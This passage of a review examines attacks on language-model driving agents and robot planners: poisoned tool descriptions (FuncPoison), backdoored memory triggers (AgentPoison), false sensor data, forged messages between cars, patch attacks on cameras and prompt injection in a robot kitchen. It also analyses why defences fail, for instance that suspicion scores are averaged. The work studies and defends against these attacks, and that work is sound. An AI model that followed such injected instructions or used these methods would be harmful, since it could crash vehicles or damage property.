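Researchers usually score plans on nuScenes by L2 error and collision rate. *GPT-Driver* (2023), which presents an earlier language-model planner, defines both. L2 error is the distance in metres between each point of the planned path and the matching point of the human driver's path. To calculate the collision rate, software places a car-sized box on each planned point and checks whether it overlaps the recorded position of another object.

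Long and Li combined the two into one criterion. The attack on sample i succeeds if

maxₜ L2ₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ > δ or the planned path collides

where L2ₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the distance from the human path at time t and δ is a threshold, usually 3 m. The attack success rate is the share of samples that meet this condition.

The 3 m threshold for a successful attack applies to distance along the road as well as sideways. A sideways deviation of 3 m would put a car into the next lane, but a car that drives steadily 3.6 km/h slower than the human did is also 3 m behind after three seconds, and a passenger would hardly notice. Even with no attacker present, 15.5% of Agent-Driver's plans meet the criterion.

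The collision rate also has faults. *Is Ego Status All You Need* points out that the usual calculation keeps the box representing the car at its original heading even when the planned path turns, so it misses some collisions and reports others that would not happen. The other road users also follow their recorded paths regardless of what the car does, so the recording can't show whether a driver behind a car that stopped without reason would brake in time or run into it.

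However, *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that open-loop evaluation is useful and fast, and that the real problem is the choice of test data and metrics. A planner can score well on nuScenes using only the car's present motion, but this matters less when studying an attack than when comparing planners. Long and Li ran the same system on the same data with and without the malicious function, so a large difference between the runs shows that the false tool changed the plan. The difference is much weaker evidence of what would have happened on the road.

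Developers still use these metrics, though often not alone. *PrismAD* (2026) reports L2 error and collision rate on nuScenes together with results from NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop safety test. NeuroNCAP gives full marks for avoiding a collision and partial marks for hitting something at lower speed, whereas the nuScenes collision rate counts all collisions equally, regardless of severity.

### Results on the two driving systems

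| System | Condition | Average L2 error | Collision rate | Success at 3 m | Success at 6 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver | No attack | 1.46 m | 0.25% | 15.5% | 2.5% |
| Agent-Driver | FuncPoison | 10.52 m | 4.58% | 86.3% | 82.3% |
| AgentThink, restructured | No attack | 1.57 m | 0.31% | 16.3% | 2.37% |
| AgentThink, restructured | FuncPoison | 9.86 m | 3.57% | 84.2% | 79.5% |

The attack's 86.3% success rate counts both plans that contain a collision and plans that depart from the human path. Only 4.58% of Agent-Driver's plans contained a collision, or about one success in nineteen. Across 6,000 samples, that would be roughly 275 plans with a collision, compared with 15 when there was no attack. This eighteenfold increase is serious, but a hasty reader might mistake the 86.3% for the share of attacks that crash the car.

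The 6 m column is the better evidence that the attack works. Few normal plans stray that far, so ordinary disagreement with the human driver explains almost none of the 82.3%. When Long and Li raised the threshold step by step from 1 to 20 m, success stayed above 80% until about 8 m and declined gradually beyond 10 m. The attack evidently produces large errors rather than just pushing borderline plans past the threshold.

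The collision rates are harder to compare with other work. For Agent-Driver without an attack, Mao and colleagues reported an average of 0.09%, while Long and Li reported 0.25%. Research groups process the recordings differently before counting collisions, which may explain the gap. Comparisons within the table are therefore safer than those between papers.

### Direct and indirect routes

Long and Li also asked whether the false result does more damage if it passes through several agents. They built three variants of the attack on Agent-Driver, all with the same poisoned description. In the direct variant, the perception agent's output went straight to the planning agent. In another, it passed through the memory agent first, and in the longest, through both the memory and reasoning agents.

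The direct route succeeded more often at low thresholds, but its success rate dropped sharply above 10 m. The two indirect routes still succeeded around 30–40% of the time when the threshold exceeded 20 m. Long and Li suggest that the intermediate agents reinforce the false information by reinterpreting it, but they did not test this explanation.

A deviation of more than 20 m within three seconds is extreme. If the car stopped instantly while the human drove on, the human would have to be travelling at more than 24 km/h to open up such a gap. The longer routes may more often end in a drastic decision such as an emergency stop, because the reasoning agent has to choose a manoeuvre before the planning agent draws the path. This is a guess, because the published curves show the size of the errors but not the manoeuvres behind them.

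Either way, the additional agents did not filter out the error. If each had been an independent check, the longest route should have been the safest at every threshold.

### Eight defences

The study tested eight defences on the direct route, all of them borrowed from research on prompt injection or on multi-agent systems:

| Defence | What it does | Success at 3 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 86.3% |
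| Paraphrasing | Rewrites prompts to break up trigger patterns | 86.3% |
| Sandwich Prevention | Wraps the user's input in trusted instructions | 86.0% |
| Delimiters | Marks where parts of the prompt begin and end | 85.8% |
| Memory Vaccines | Puts safe entries into the memory beforehand | 85.2% |
| Boundary Awareness | Labels tool outputs so that the model does not confuse them with other text | 84.3% |
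| Explicit Reminder | Shows the model examples of injection as a warning | 81.0% |
| Safety Instruction | Adds safety constraints to the agents' prompts | 79.0% |
| Instructional Prevention | Tells the model to restrict its behaviour | 78.7% |

In their text, Long and Li call Boundary Awareness the strongest defence, citing an attack success rate of 84.3%. But in their table, three other defences did better, and Instructional Prevention had the best result at 78.7%. The introduction also claims success rates above 86% under instruction-level constraints and boundary awareness, which the table does not support either. These errors don't change the overall finding, but they affected the later tests on longer, indirect routes. Long and Li chose Boundary Awareness and Safety Instruction for those tests and left out Instructional Prevention.

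With 6,000 samples, random variation in each rate is about half a percentage point, so Paraphrasing, Sandwich Prevention and Delimiters are indistinguishable from no defence. The three best results are real improvements, and all three come from telling the model to be careful. But the attack adds about 71 points to the 15.5% rate that occurs without it, and Instructional Prevention removes fewer than 8 of those points.

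Indirect attacks through memory still succeeded more than 50% of the time at a threshold of 15 m when both chosen defences were used together. In some configurations, a defence made the attack more successful. Long and Li attribute this to side effects on the system's behaviour.

Where the defences act helps explain their poor results. Sandwich Prevention protects against a malicious user, but the false description arrives as part of the system's own documentation. Boundary Awareness labels tool output, which is too late if the agent has already selected the wrong tool. None of the eight defences checks where a function came from or compares its output with a second source. Long and Li conclude that defences should verify the origin and meaning of function calls. Design measures of this kind, such as signed tools, are discussed later.

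### Poisoned memories

Attacks on shared stores predate *FuncPoison*. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted false experience in the memory of Agent-Driver and of two agents outside driving. They added 20 records to a memory of about 23,000. The planted records have no effect until a short trigger phrase appears in the agent's query, which makes the memory search return them ahead of all others.

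To make this work, the attacker has to find a suitable phrase. The memory search uses an embedder, a model that converts text into a vector so that similar texts lie close together. Chen and colleagues looked for a trigger x that minimises

L_uni(x) + λL_cpt(x)

The first term gets smaller as queries with the trigger move away from ordinary queries. The second gets smaller as the triggered queries move closer to one another, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Together, they push triggered queries into a small region of the vector space that contains only the planted records. Two constraints keep the trigger phrase readable and make the harmful action likely. The search assumes full access to the embedder, but the phrases often worked on other embedders too.

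The planted driving records were real scenes in which the recorded action was to stop. Chen and colleagues added only a trigger phrase, so the model could learn to associate the phrase with stopping. A reviewer who checked each record for a dangerous or wrong action would find none.

The test used 250 nuScenes samples and measured each stage of the attack separately. With GPT-3.5 and one type of embedder, all the retrieved records were poisoned in 80.0% of the tests. When that happened, the agent chose a sudden stop in 68.5% of cases. The final path strayed from the human driver's path by more than a set amount in 56.8% of all tests. When the trigger was absent, the attack lowered accuracy only slightly, from 91.6% to 91.1%.

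The average success rate above 80% given in the abstract corresponds to the retrieval of poisoned records. End-to-end success rates on Agent-Driver were between 54.7% and 59.6% across four combinations of model and embedder. Chen and colleagues mention collisions as an example of final impact, but the end-to-end criterion is a deviation averaged over three seconds and does not measure collisions.

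In one combination, which used a fine-tuned Llama 3 model, the agent chose the sudden stop in 94.7% of the cases where it had retrieved the planted records, but the end-to-end success rate was only 54.7%. Some of the stops must have changed the car's path too little to count, perhaps because the car was already moving slowly or because the planner did not fully carry out the decision.

Two common defences had a limited effect. A filter that rejects unusual text lowered the attack's end-to-end success rate from 56.8% to 47.2%, and rephrasing the query lowered it to 50.0%. The same filter cut the success rate of GCG, an older method that produces gibberish triggers, to 4.6%.

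The weakest part of the scenario is how the trigger gets into the query. Agent-Driver's original search compares numerical vectors, which have no obvious place for an English phrase. Chen and colleagues trained text embedders on Agent-Driver's data for their tests. An attacker would have to control some text in the query as well as part of the memory, and a car that builds its query from sensor values may give the attacker no way to insert text.

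Long and Li included *AgentPoison* and four other earlier attacks as baselines on Agent-Driver, and concluded that theirs was the strongest. Their figures for these baselines look odd next to the ones that Chen and colleagues had published a year before:

| Attack on Agent-Driver | Chen and colleagues: all retrieved records poisoned | Chen and colleagues: end-to-end success | Long and Li: success at 3 m |
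|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 18.5% | 37.8% | 18.5% |
| AutoDAN | 57.6% | 53.6% | 55.6% |
| CPA | 55.8% | 48.7% | 56.8% |
| BadChain | 43.2% | 44.0% | 43.2% |
| AgentPoison | 80.0% | 56.8% | 80.6% |

Two of Long and Li's success rates are identical to the earlier retrieval rates, and the other three are within two points, even though the quantities are unrelated. The retrieval rate is the share of memory searches that return only planted records, while the success rate is the share of paths that deviate or collide. The match might be coincidence, but until someone explains it, the ranking of attacks is not reliable evidence that a function library is more dangerous to leave open than a memory.

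There are other reasons to be cautious about the ranking. Long and Li describe CPA, the Corpus Poisoning Attack, as corrupting a model's training data, but Chen and colleagues used it to poison the store that the agent searches. Long and Li also write that *AgentPoison* usually needs many planted entries, but Chen and colleagues needed 20, and a single entry gave an average retrieval rate of 62%. Long and Li did not run *AgentPoison* on AgentThink, where the baselines reached between 22.8% and 60.7% at 3 m. These doubts do not affect the comparison between *FuncPoison* and no attack.

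### False objects from the sensors

An attacker who can fool a car's sensors does not need access to its software. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2024) tests how four driving agents respond when object detection or tracking gives false results. For example, lasers aimed at a lidar sensor can make false objects appear or hide real ones, and a patch on a traffic sign can make a detector misread it.

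The scenes came from the CARLA simulator, but the test resembles one on recordings because the agent made one decision from a short sequence of frames, and that decision did not change the frames. Each agent faced 46 scenarios with false detections (14 with misread objects, 14 with removed objects and 18 with invented objects) and 20 in which the attack shifted the tracked position of a vehicle or pedestrian. An attack succeeded if the agent's decision would lead to a crash or a traffic violation.

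| Agent | Successful attacks with false detections | Successful attacks with false tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver | 33 of 46 (72%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| DiLu | 35 of 46 (76%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| GPT-Driver | 14 of 46 (30%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| LLM-Assist | 27 of 46 (59%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |

Overall, 63.26% of the attacks succeeded. There were only 20 tracking scenarios, so one different decision changes an agent's rate by five points, and the ranking of the four agents in that column means little. Song and colleagues also had to adapt the agents to the new data, and they filled Agent-Driver's memory with scenes from their own collection of normal driving.

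Correct experience stored in memory can make things worse. In one scenario, the car approached a stop sign at 43 km/h, and the attack changed the sign to a 100 km/h speed limit. Agent-Driver retrieved a normal scene in which holding the speed had been right, cited it as support, and did not slow down. GPT-Driver mentioned in its answer that the sign had changed but did not brake either.

Song and colleagues assumed that text-based agents of this kind were safe from prompt injection. They reasoned that software builds the query from a fixed template, so an attacker could alter values such as a speed or a position but could not add sentences. A year later, *FuncPoison* showed that an attacker can add sentences through function descriptions, which are free text that the software copies into the prompt.

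The proposed defence, HUDSON, is an agent that reads the driving software's perception results over several frames. It prompts a language model to look for inconsistencies, such as a stop sign on a motorway, a pedestrian moving at 70 km/h, or a vehicle that vanishes between frames. The model then picks a manoeuvre from a short list and explains its choice.

HUDSON with GPT-4 detected 83.27% of the attacks in 3,300 attack cases and, according to the paper's text, made a safe decision in 86.36%. The second figure may be too high, because the text gives 88% safe decisions for tracking attacks, while the four tracking results in the table average 77.5%. Using that average would lower the total to about 83%. Without the special instructions, GPT-4 detected none of the attacks in a smaller set of 330 cases and made a safe decision in 14.54%, so the instructions clearly made the difference.

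GPT-4 did not always respond correctly after noticing an attack. When the attack fabricated a stop sign, GPT-4 flagged the scene as inconsistent in 90% of cases but avoided the unnecessary stop in only 13.33%. It often described the sign as suspicious but stopped anyway as a precaution. In 100 normal scenes, it raised seven false alarms, five of them because the road was empty, and slowed down unnecessarily in ten.

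HUDSON has two further weaknesses as a protection against a poisoned library. First, it relies on the car having seen correct data before the attack begins. In the tests, four clean frames came before three false ones, but a malicious function can give consistent false results from the first frame, leaving no sudden change to notice. Second, it is slow with GPT-4, which took 11.8 seconds on average to answer. A car at 43 km/h travels about 140 m in that time. The smaller open models answered in two to three seconds but made fewer safe decisions.

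### From a false plan to a dangerous car

All the results in *FuncPoison* assume that the attacker can write to the function library. Long and Li did not attack a tool repository or show that a carmaker would accept a tool without review, so their rates don't measure how likely an attacker is to gain that access.

The attack as tested would also be easy to notice. It is always active, so a developer who reran a standard benchmark after updating the library would see the average error rise from 1.46 m to 10.52 m. Long and Li call their attack stealthy because it gets past defences in the prompt, which is a narrower claim than being hard to notice. *AgentPoison* is harder to notice because the agent drives almost normally until the trigger appears. A malicious function that waited for a particular situation might both get past prompt defences and go unnoticed in a benchmark, but this experiment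 did not test one.

Agent-Driver ran on fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, which is now an old model, and Long and Li do not name the language model behind their restructured AgentThink. A newer model might be less likely to treat documentation as instructions, or it might follow examples even more closely. The published data do not show which is true. No independent replication of *FuncPoison* seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

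The components that the attacks exploited are still in use. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight*, from September 2026, describes 20 core tools whose results the model can add to its current picture of the scene. False results reached the model in Agent-Driver in much the same way. Text memories have changed more. The examples in *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* are notes that the car itself wrote within the last eight or nine seconds, such as a note that it had stopped for a red light. An attacker could not plant such notes weeks in advance, as was possible in *AgentPoison*, and would have to make the car write a false one.

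Finally, the pipeline that Long and Li describe ends with the planning agent, whose plan was scored without a separate component to reject dangerous paths. *LLM4AD* (2024), a review of language models in driving, argues that such agents should never directly control safety-critical functions and that a separate, fast control system should make the final decision. Whether this would help depends on what information that system has. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a manipulated image made a driving model predict a left turn, but rules based on the car's GPS position prevented the attack from taking effect. Such rules could also catch a false turn in Agent-Driver, but not an emergency stop on the correct road or a plan to drive on because a poisoned function has reported the lane ahead as empty.

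## Attacks tested in driving simulators

Closed-loop simulation can show whether an error grows or the car recovers. Long and Li's tests of their function-library attack could not show this because they used recorded scenes. A car that drifts slightly towards the kerb plans its next movement from an unfamiliar view and may drift further. But if the false input lasts only a second, the car may have time to steer back.

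*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* provides some evidence of recovery in driving agents without language models. Two of its three agents had GPS rules of the kind that blocked a false left turn. Printed patterns meant to steer a car off course had to get past such rules and the agent's own controllers, whereas patterns meant to stop a car often worked on several agents. An attacker may therefore find it easier to stop a car than to make it take a wrong turn.

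The most detailed closed-loop study of language-model agents that depend on one another is *SafeCoop* (October 2025), in which Gao and colleagues attacked the messages between cars.

### Four attacks on messages between cars

Gao and colleagues placed four connected cars in each of 32 critical scenarios, among simulated vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Each car ran LangCoop, an existing language-based driving agent, on GPT-4.1-mini and could exchange messages within 200 metres. The study covers four types of attack, ordered by the access they require.

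An attacker who can only jam the radio can block messages. The experiment simulated this by randomly dropping parts of messages or cutting off communication between pairs of cars. An attacker who can intercept messages can also delay them or resend old ones alongside current ones, so that cars receive genuine but outdated information.

The third attack, false content, requires the ability to rewrite messages. Gao and colleagues used several methods:

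- A language model invented an emergency, such as a motorcycle swerving into the lane.
- Another prompt moved every described object 50 metres north and 30 metres west.
- A third method added an instruction to the sender's stated intention, for example that there was no need to yield to pedestrians.
- Random errors altered the sender's reported position, speed or heading.

The added instruction is a prompt injection sent by radio, while the invented motorcycle is a false report, which can cause harm without containing an instruction. The published results combine all these methods, so they don't show which was the most dangerous.

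In the fourth attack, known as a Sybil attack, the attacker poses as several vehicles at once. Gao and colleagues combined it with false content, expecting a false report to be more convincing if several vehicles seemed to make it.

Today's V2X systems offer fewer openings for such attacks. According to *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026), the core safety messages between vehicles contain only structured numbers, while free text arrives through side channels such as roadside advisories, maintenance notices and navigation updates. The paper's threat model also includes attackers with valid credentials. A digital signature can prove which vehicle sent a message, but a vehicle with a valid key can still send a false one.

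### Why false messages scored worse than none

The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor:

Driving score = route completion × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Each infraction contributes one factor r, which is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, and 0.70 for running out of time or driving too slowly. A car that completes 80% of its route and hits one other vehicle therefore scores 0.80 × 0.60 = 48%.

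| Condition | Driving score | Route completed | Pedestrian collisions per km | Vehicle collisions per km | Fixed-object collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest messages | 55.94% | 72.07% | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| No messages | 34.72% | 55.71% | 0.65 | 1.04 | 0.75 |
| Lost messages | 39.60% | 58.02% | 0.88 | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| Delayed or replayed messages | 42.30% | 58.08% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
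| False content | 30.31% | 42.63% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| False content and forged identities | 35.13% | 49.32% | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.10 |

Messages with false content cut the score by nearly half, to 4.41 points below that of cars that received no messages.

But the cars that received false content crashed less often than the cars without messages, with 1.41 collisions per kilometre in total compared with 2.44. They had a lower driving score because they completed much less of their routes. The paper does not explain why they completed less, but invented emergencies that call for hard braking might well leave a car standing. A stationary car can be dangerous in traffic, but the driving score alone could wrongly suggest that these cars crashed more.

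The 4.41-point gap is also small for this kind of test, and Gao and colleagues publish no error ranges. In another CARLA study, *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated every condition three times because simulated traffic varies, and reported driving-score spreads of up to 4.79 points. The drop of more than 25 points from honest to false messages is far larger than that. It is therefore fairly certain that false messages can cancel the benefit of cooperation, but less certain that they leave a car worse off than receiving no messages.

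A control experiment makes the comparison with silence harder to interpret. When Gao and colleagues gave cars without messages 4,096 meaningless characters (rows of dots), the driving score rose from 34.72% to 40.02%. They suggest that a longer prompt gives the model more computation before it answers. If so, the false messages must also have helped somewhat by lengthening the prompt, and their content must have lowered the score by more than the 4.41 points measured. If the rise was only random variation, the 4.41-point gap could be random too.

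### Forged identities did not amplify the harm

Adding three forged vehicles raised the driving score under false content from 30.31% to 35.13%. Gao and colleagues also tested ten forged vehicles, which gave 37.78%, and twenty, which gave 35.51%. They again attribute the rise to the extra computation that comes with longer input.

This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it against other explanations. For instance, the forged reports may have contradicted one another, making each less convincing. An attacker who coordinated the stories might do better. The result shows only that this version of the attack did not gain from extra identities. Even so, the scores were at most about three points above the 34.72% scored by cars driving without messages.

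### A defence that averages suspicion

In the defence, three language-model agents examine each incoming message. All three use GPT-4.1, a larger model than the one that drives the cars. Each agent gives the message a score from 1 to 5. The paper calls this a trust score, although a high score means the message is suspicious.

The first agent, the firewall, looks for harmful information or malicious intent in the message's wording. It scores each relevant field separately and keeps the highest score. The second agent converts the message to the receiving car's point of view and compares it with the front camera image, again keeping the highest score. The third agent looks for consensus and averages the scores from three checks: whether the sender disagrees with the majority of vehicles, whether the message contradicts the receiving car's own description of the scene, and whether it conflicts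 with what the same sender reported a moment earlier.

The system then takes the mean of the three agents' scores:

s = (s_firewall + s_perception + s_consensus) / 3

If s is above 2.5, the car ignores the sender.

Suppose a message describes the lane ahead as clear while the front camera shows a pedestrian in it. The wording is harmless, so the firewall gives the message a 1. The perception agent gives it a 5 because it contradicts the camera. If the consensus agent gives it a 1, the mean is (1 + 5 + 1)/3 = 2.33, and the car accepts the message.

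For this to happen, the consensus agent must also miss the contradiction. If its comparison with the car's own description scored 5 and its other two checks scored 1, the consensus score would be 2.33. The overall mean would then be 2.78, and the car would reject the message. But the driving model writes that description, so the comparison could fail if the model had overlooked the pedestrian.

Averaging causes a more serious problem with malicious instructions. A message might describe the scene accurately but add that there is no need to yield to pedestrians. The firewall should give it a 5. The other two agents look mainly for factual contradictions, and if they find none, both give it a 1, so the mean is again 2.33. Gao and colleagues keep the firewall's highest field score so that one dangerous field is enough to flag a message, but the averaging that follows defeats this purpose. Rejecting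 a message whenever any agent gives a 5 would fix this, but would probably cause more false alarms.

The camera check cannot test claims about objects that the receiving car cannot see, and no change of formula can fix this. Vehicles often have different views, so the agent has to leave such objects out of the check. Warnings about hidden objects are among the main reasons to connect cars, but a warning about a pedestrian behind a parked lorry will pass the check whether it is true or false.

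### How much the defence recovered

The defence raised the driving score under false content from 30.31% to 51.27%, a gain of 20.96 points, or 69.15% relative to the attacked score. The abstract calls this a "69.15% driving score improvement", which is easy to misread as a final score of 69.15%, well above what the cars achieved with honest messages. With forged identities as well, the score rose from 35.13% to 52.62%. With delayed or replayed messages, it rose only from 42.30% to 46.26%.

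Detection results follow a similar pattern. Gao and colleagues measured detection by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged senders that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious senders that are flagged). F1 was 67.32% for false content with forged identities, 62.25% for false content alone and 33.43% for delayed or replayed messages. Old messages are hard to detect because they were true when written, and a stream with a constant delay is internally consistent.

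A detector could get an F1 score of 67% by catching about half of the malicious senders and never accusing an honest one, or by catching all of them but being wrong in about half of its accusations. The paper does not report precision and recall separately or test the defence with only honest senders, so it does not show how much useful cooperation the defence blocks when there is no attack.

To see what each agent contributed, Gao and colleagues added them one at a time:

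| Active agents | Driving score, delayed or replayed messages | F1 | Driving score, false content and forged identities | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.30% | | 35.13% | |
| Firewall | 41.00% | 14.72% | 49.29% | 55.24% |
| Firewall and perception | 45.19% | 28.61% | 51.78% | 62.13% |
| All three | 46.26% | 33.43% | 52.62% | 67.32% |

The firewall alone provided 14.16 of the 17.49 points gained against false content with forged identities. It did not help against old messages, whose wording is normal. Under false content with forged identities, collisions with other vehicles rose from 0.43 per kilometre with the firewall alone to 0.65 with all three agents, while the cars completed more of their routes. These figures contradict Gao and colleagues' claim that the full defence also gave the lowest collision rates.

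The choice of language model mattered more than the number of agents. On false content with forged identities, GPT-4.1-mini reached an F1 of 14.48% and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano 6.85%, while Qwen-2.5-72B reached 51.35%, Claude Sonnet 4 72.51% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 74.65%. The 67.32% in the abstract is therefore the best result for GPT-4.1, not for the whole study. GPT-4.1-mini also drove the cars, so a controller that used its driving model to check incoming messages might miss most malicious senders. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at detecting false messages or at writing convincing ones.

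### The simulator waits for the models

The SafeCoop simulations pause while the models answer, which is a common convention. *AD²* (2026), which tests attacks on driving agents that don't use language models, also makes the simulator wait for the agent before computing the next 0.05-second step. Pausing keeps experiments orderly, but it also means that a defence's slowness doesn't affect the results.

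SafeCoop's three defence agents ran in parallel and took 0.98 seconds in total with GPT-4.1, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres. With Claude Sonnet 4, the second-best detector, they took 3.10 seconds. These times cover only the defence. None of the models met the limit of 20 to 500 milliseconds that Gao and colleagues give for real-time use.

Because the simulator pauses traffic while the model computes, it may also understate the harm from forged identities. If long messages help because the model computes for longer, that benefit comes without delay only while traffic is paused. On a road, twenty forged vehicles would add twenty messages to check before the car could act, so an attacker might use them to slow it down.

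*Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) describes a simple way to include delay in a simulation. If the model takes longer than one simulation step, the car keeps its old steering, throttle and brake settings until the answer would have arrived. Delay can greatly affect driving even without an attacker. In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026), a language-model driver took 89 milliseconds per decision in a simulation with 50-millisecond steps, so it repeated an old command at every other step. A redesigned version that issued a new command at every step raised route completion from 37.0% to 94.0%.

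The driving score rose only from 28.8% to 32.9%, apparently because the car incurred many more penalties over the longer distance it drove. Each version had only two runs, but the example again shows why route completion and infractions need to be read separately, because a car that stops early has little opportunity to hit anything.

Hardware and scheduling are improving, but delay remains a problem. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) measured an average delay of 539.0 milliseconds for the driving model SimLingo on a recent graphics card and cut this to 280.9 by running the model only when needed. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), general-purpose models drove a real Toyota Corolla slowly around a course of traffic cones, and the car could keep moving while the model computed. Of four current models, only GPT-6 Astra finished the course, on its second attempt. The test included no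 attacks, but it shows how much a simulator can leave out if it pauses while the model computes.

### Attacks through the camera

Other closed-loop studies of language-model drivers mostly test attacks on a single car through its camera, not through shared messages, memories or tools. They are useful for comparing how much an attack matters once the car moves.

Wang and colleagues altered the camera images of LMDrive, a language-model driver, once every 50 frames. They had GPT-4o work backwards from a desired driving error to a false description of the scene that would lead to it. They then adjusted the pixels so that a separate image-and-text model matched the picture to the false description. The attacker needed no access to LMDrive itself, but had to tamper with the images.

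Averaged over three runs, the driving score fell from 49.29% to 39.99%. In one example, the car left a straight road and hit a fence. The 9.3-point drop is much smaller than the 25-point drop under false messages, but the systems, routes and attacks were different. Among rival attacks, AnyAttack was the most effective when models answered questions about recorded scenes, while SGA lowered the driving score most in CARLA. The gap between the two was only about four points, so random variation may have contributed to the change in ranking.

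The same researchers attached printed patches to a stop sign and an obstacle on a track for two small robot cars. One language model wrote commands such as "Keep going straight", and a second translated them into wheel speeds and steering angles. This arrangement resembles the agent chains in earlier sections because the second model acted on whatever command it received. The cars completed 13 of 18 runs without patches and 2 of 18 with them, a drop of 61.11 percentage points that the abstract reports as 61.11%.

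Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, placed adversarial posters on a bus shelter and a motorway billboard in the CARLA driving simulator. The three driving models tested gave the unsafe recommendation that the attacker wanted in 73.5–76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8–6.3% without the posters. These figures measure how often the models gave that recommendation rather than how often the car crashed. In the motorway scenario, the attacker wanted the car to turn right into a concrete barrier, yet the researchers collected frames until the car had passed the billboard. A car that obeyed the first such recommendation would probably not have got that far. Although the paper calls its experiments closed-loop, its success rate is closer to an open-loop measure.

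In Fernandez and colleagues' tests, the wrong recommendations persisted for an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames, taken half a second apart, so a filter that waited for three to five frames to agree would not have removed them. The wrong recommendations lasted longest in LeapVAD. The researchers attribute this to its memory of past examples, but they did not test LeapVAD without the memory, so this remains a hypothesis.

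Misleading surroundings may cause failures even without an optimised pattern. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) started LMDrive 5 to 10 metres before places designed to confuse its perception of the lane. It reports failure in 77.5% of runs, compared with 11.25% in ordinary surroundings. The two rates cannot both come from 40 runs (eight cases repeated five times), because 11.25% of 40 is 4.5. This discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion because the gap is so large, but starting so close also left the car little time to recover.

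### Comparing scores between studies

Even studies that all report a driving score are hard to compare. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) lists scores of 48.8 for LangCoop and 88.53 for CoLMDriver, another cooperative system, but the scores come from different CARLA tests. SafeCoop's score of 55.94% therefore does not prove that its cars drove worse than others. Its route completion is easier to interpret. Even with honest messages and no attacker, the cars left more than a quarter of their routes unfinished. The same attack may affect such a weak driver quite differently from a competent one.

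Scoring rules can also change how serious an attack looks. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares two protocols for the same benchmark. One multiplies the driving score by 0.70 for each minimum-speed infraction. The other reports speed separately and allows more time, so the same model gets a higher driving score. An attack that makes a car drive very slowly, like the planted speed advice in Eslami and Yu's trials, could look severe under the first protocol and almost harmless under the second.

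In the more recent *CoLMIN* (2026), language models in several vehicles negotiate over alternative paths until they agree. The paper's abstract reports better driving in difficult CARLA scenarios and mentions no attacks. A false message in such a system could affect the joint plan as well as one car's perception of the road, and the SafeCoop results cannot show how far that effect would extend.

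## Tests on simulated robots and industrial controllers

LLaMAR, a planner for robot teams, chooses every robot's actions in a single model call. An attacker who can alter that call's input therefore doesn't need false information to pass between agents or vehicles, as it had to in the driving studies. Nagaraja and colleagues tested the effect of adding a few sentences to the input. They ran the tests in one kitchen in AI2-THOR, which simulates household rooms with objects that robots can move, open and break.

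### Two ways into the prompt

The researchers tried both direct injection, through the task description, and indirect injection, through a robot's observations. LLaMAR can't read text in images, so they added the injected sentences directly to the list of observations. A real camera would sometimes misread or miss a printed notice, so they treat their success rates as an upper bound. The attacker knows the surroundings and the robots' names but not the wording of the system's prompts. The system has no filter for suspicious text.

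The attacker's goal is either to break a mug and an egg or to shut a knife in the microwave, which takes four actions in the right order. The researchers recorded both the share of these actions that the model attempted and the share that the robots completed. A separate program without a language model read these results from the simulator, so a deceived model could not distort them.

The first tests used five kinds of text on a single robot that had to carry three foods to the fridge. Without an attack, the robot finished the task in 7 of 10 runs. The table shows the results for the breaking goal, with ten runs for each kind of text, five through each channel.

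| Kind of text | Attacker's actions completed | Runs in which the robot finished its task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain order | 35% | 7 of 10 |
| Order that claims system authority | 50% | 0 of 10 |
| False safety notice | 65% | 2 of 10 |
| False report of a fault that blocks the task | 10% | 0 of 10 |
| Order in the format of robot commands | 65% | 3 of 10 |

The false fault report rarely achieved the attacker's goal, but in every run it stopped the robot from doing its job, which would be enough for an attacker who only wants to halt the work.

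The numbers of attempted and completed actions were almost equal throughout. Once the model chose a harmful action, the rest of the software carried it out. The simulator rejected only one attempt, because the robot was not in a position to perform it.

The knife goal was harder to achieve than the other goal, especially through the observations. For the three kinds of text tested on both goals, the average share of completed actions through the observations was 63% for the other goal and 15% for the knife goal. Through the task description, the shares were 57% and 45%. Nagaraja and colleagues explain that the Planner reads the task description and builds the attacker's steps into its list of subtasks, whereas text in the observations reaches only the Actor. This explanation is incomplete at best, because in a later experiment in the same paper the Planner read text from a robot's observations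 and added harmful subtasks.

Two further tasks showed lasting damage. When the mug was one of the items the robot had to put away, the robot broke it in 19 of 20 runs, always before trying to put it in the fridge, so it could no longer finish the task even if it resumed it. In a slicing task, a false notice among the observations seemed to improve performance. The robot succeeded in 4 of 5 runs, compared with 2 of 10 without an attack. The notice drew attention to the egg, and AI2-THOR lets a robot slice an egg that it has already broken, which would not be possible in a real kitchen.

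### From one robot to its teammates

Nagaraja and colleagues used the false safety notice and the breaking goal for the team tests. They added the notice to one robot's observations and left the others' clean. Each row of the table represents five runs.

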